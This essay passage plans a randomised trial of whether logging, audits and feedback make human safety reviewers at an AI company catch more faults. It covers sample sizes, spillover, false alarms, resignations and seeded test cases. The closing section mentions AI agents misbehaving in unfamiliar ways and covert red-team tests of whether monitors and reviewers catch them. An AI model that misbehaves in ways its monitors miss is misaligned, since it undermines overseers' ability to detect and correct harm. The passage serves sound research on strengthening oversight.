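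A test with four groups needs more reviewers than a test with two. If the company makes three comparisons and divides the 5% significance threshold by three to allow for this, it needs 38 reviewers per group, or 152 in all. This assumes that the groups in each comparison differ by 10 percentage points. If logging alone raised the catch rate from 70% to 75% and audits raised it to 80%, the company would need over 100 reviewers per group to show that audits added to the effect of logging. A company with 60 reviewers should run only two groups, comparing its existing system with the full package it might adopt. It would have a fair chance of learning whether the package was worth adopting, but not which part worked.

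### Randomise reviewers or teams?

Randomising whole teams reduces the kind of spillover that may have affected some police trials, but it requires a much larger trial. If teams have eight members, and sharing a manager and habits produces a correlation of 0.02 between teammates' results, the multiplier rises from 1.95 to 4.75 and each group needs nine teams, or 72 reviewers.

Randomising individuals would still need fewer people unless roughly 40% of the benefit spilled over to the control group. But any spillover would make the trial underestimate the benefit. If the true improvement were 10 points and 30% of it spilled over, the trial would show an improvement of only 7 points.

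Assigning raters individually is probably better when they work alone at home and hardly know each other. Assigning whole teams makes more sense for safety reviewers who sit together and discuss difficult cases. It is also safer for testing audits, because a manager who starts to discipline recorded reviewers is likely to treat the others differently too.

A company with very few reviewers could instead switch detailed logging on and off on random days, with a clear sign on the screen. Fetzer and colleagues report that camera-free days in the Santa Catarina trial were kept secret until the evening before, when only the armoury that issued the cameras was told, so that nobody could plan around them. Because this design compares reviewers with themselves, it would need only about 14 people, each with 20 seeded cases on logged days and 20 on unlogged days. But it would not detect good habits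 that carried over to unlogged days, as officers' better reporting did in Brazil. It would also be of little use for testing feedback, since what reviewers learn one day stays with them the next.

### Count false alarms, time and resignations too

Tennis officials and baseball umpires partly traded one kind of mistake for another when players could challenge their calls, so the trial should also include harmless seeded cases that look suspicious, to measure false alarms. Airports often lack this check. Buser and colleagues couldn't count false alarms because the system recorded only the total number of bags screeners rejected, including many rejected for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid.

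Signal detection theory distinguishes between people's ability to tell harmful cases from harmless ones and their readiness to call a case harmful. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of harmful cases and wrongly escalate 10% of harmless ones. In the standard version of the theory, if they raised their catch rate to 80% just by escalating more readily, their false alarm rate would rise to about 17%. Buser explains that X-ray screening fits a different version better, in which images with threats vary more than images without them. With the values she cites, the false alarm rate would rise to about 23%. If a company saw its catch rate rise to 80% and its false alarm rate to 20%, it would therefore have little reason to think that its reviewers had become better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

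The company should report the time spent per case and count any increase as a drawback of recording. If recorded reviewers catch more faults but take 30% longer, the company should ask whether hiring more people and shortening everyone's queue would have brought the same improvement.

Resignations can distort the catch rate, because the recorded group's average will rise if its careless reviewers leave. The company should report how the leavers scored in the pilot, and count the seeded cases they finished before leaving towards the catch rate. When it analyses the results, it should also keep everyone in the group the lottery assigned them to, whatever happened later, as Yokum and colleagues did when some officers didn't use their assigned cameras. A trial of this size can give only a rough warning about resignations, because detecting a rise in the resignation rate from 10% to 20% would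 take about 200 reviewers per group.

Seeding can also cause resentment. In *Airport security contradictions*, Bassetti (2018) studied an Italian airport where a change to threat image projection had unforeseen effects that could increase workers' resistance. Reviewers should at least be able to dispute the official answer to a seeded case once the trial is over, because some of those answers will be wrong and a careful reviewer is the person most likely to notice.

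Reviewers may be careful for the first few weeks simply because the logging is new, so the trial should last at least six months. The company could decide in advance to take the main result from the last two months, with 20 seeded cases per reviewer in that period, and use earlier results to see whether the effect grows or fades. Publishing this plan before the trial starts would make it harder to pick the most flattering month afterwards.

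### What the trial would miss

Many companies don't have enough reviewers for such a trial, especially red-teamers. A red-teamer might take days to find one weakness planted in a test model. If each person searched for four weaknesses, the trial would need 84 red-teamers per group. Several companies could pool their results, but they would have to plant the same weaknesses and record their staff in the same way.

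Serious faults are too rare in real cases for the company to measure whether recording helps reviewers catch them. Suppose 29 reviewers each handle 500 real cases a month for six months, and one case in 10,000 is seriously harmful. The group would see about nine such cases but would need at least 290 to detect a 10-point improvement. So the company would have to rely on seeded faults and assume that people who catch more of them also catch more of the real serious ones.

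That assumption is weakest for new kinds of harm, because a company can plant only faults that it already knows how to recognise. Reviewers could become very good at catching those and still miss an agent that misbehaves in an unfamiliar way. Occasional covert tests would help. A red-teamer could get a real agent to do something harmful in a test account, in a way that the writers of the seeded cases hadn't thought of, and see whether the monitor and the reviewers catch it. If reviewers with high scores on seeded cases were no better than other reviewers at catching these, the company would know not to rely on the scores.
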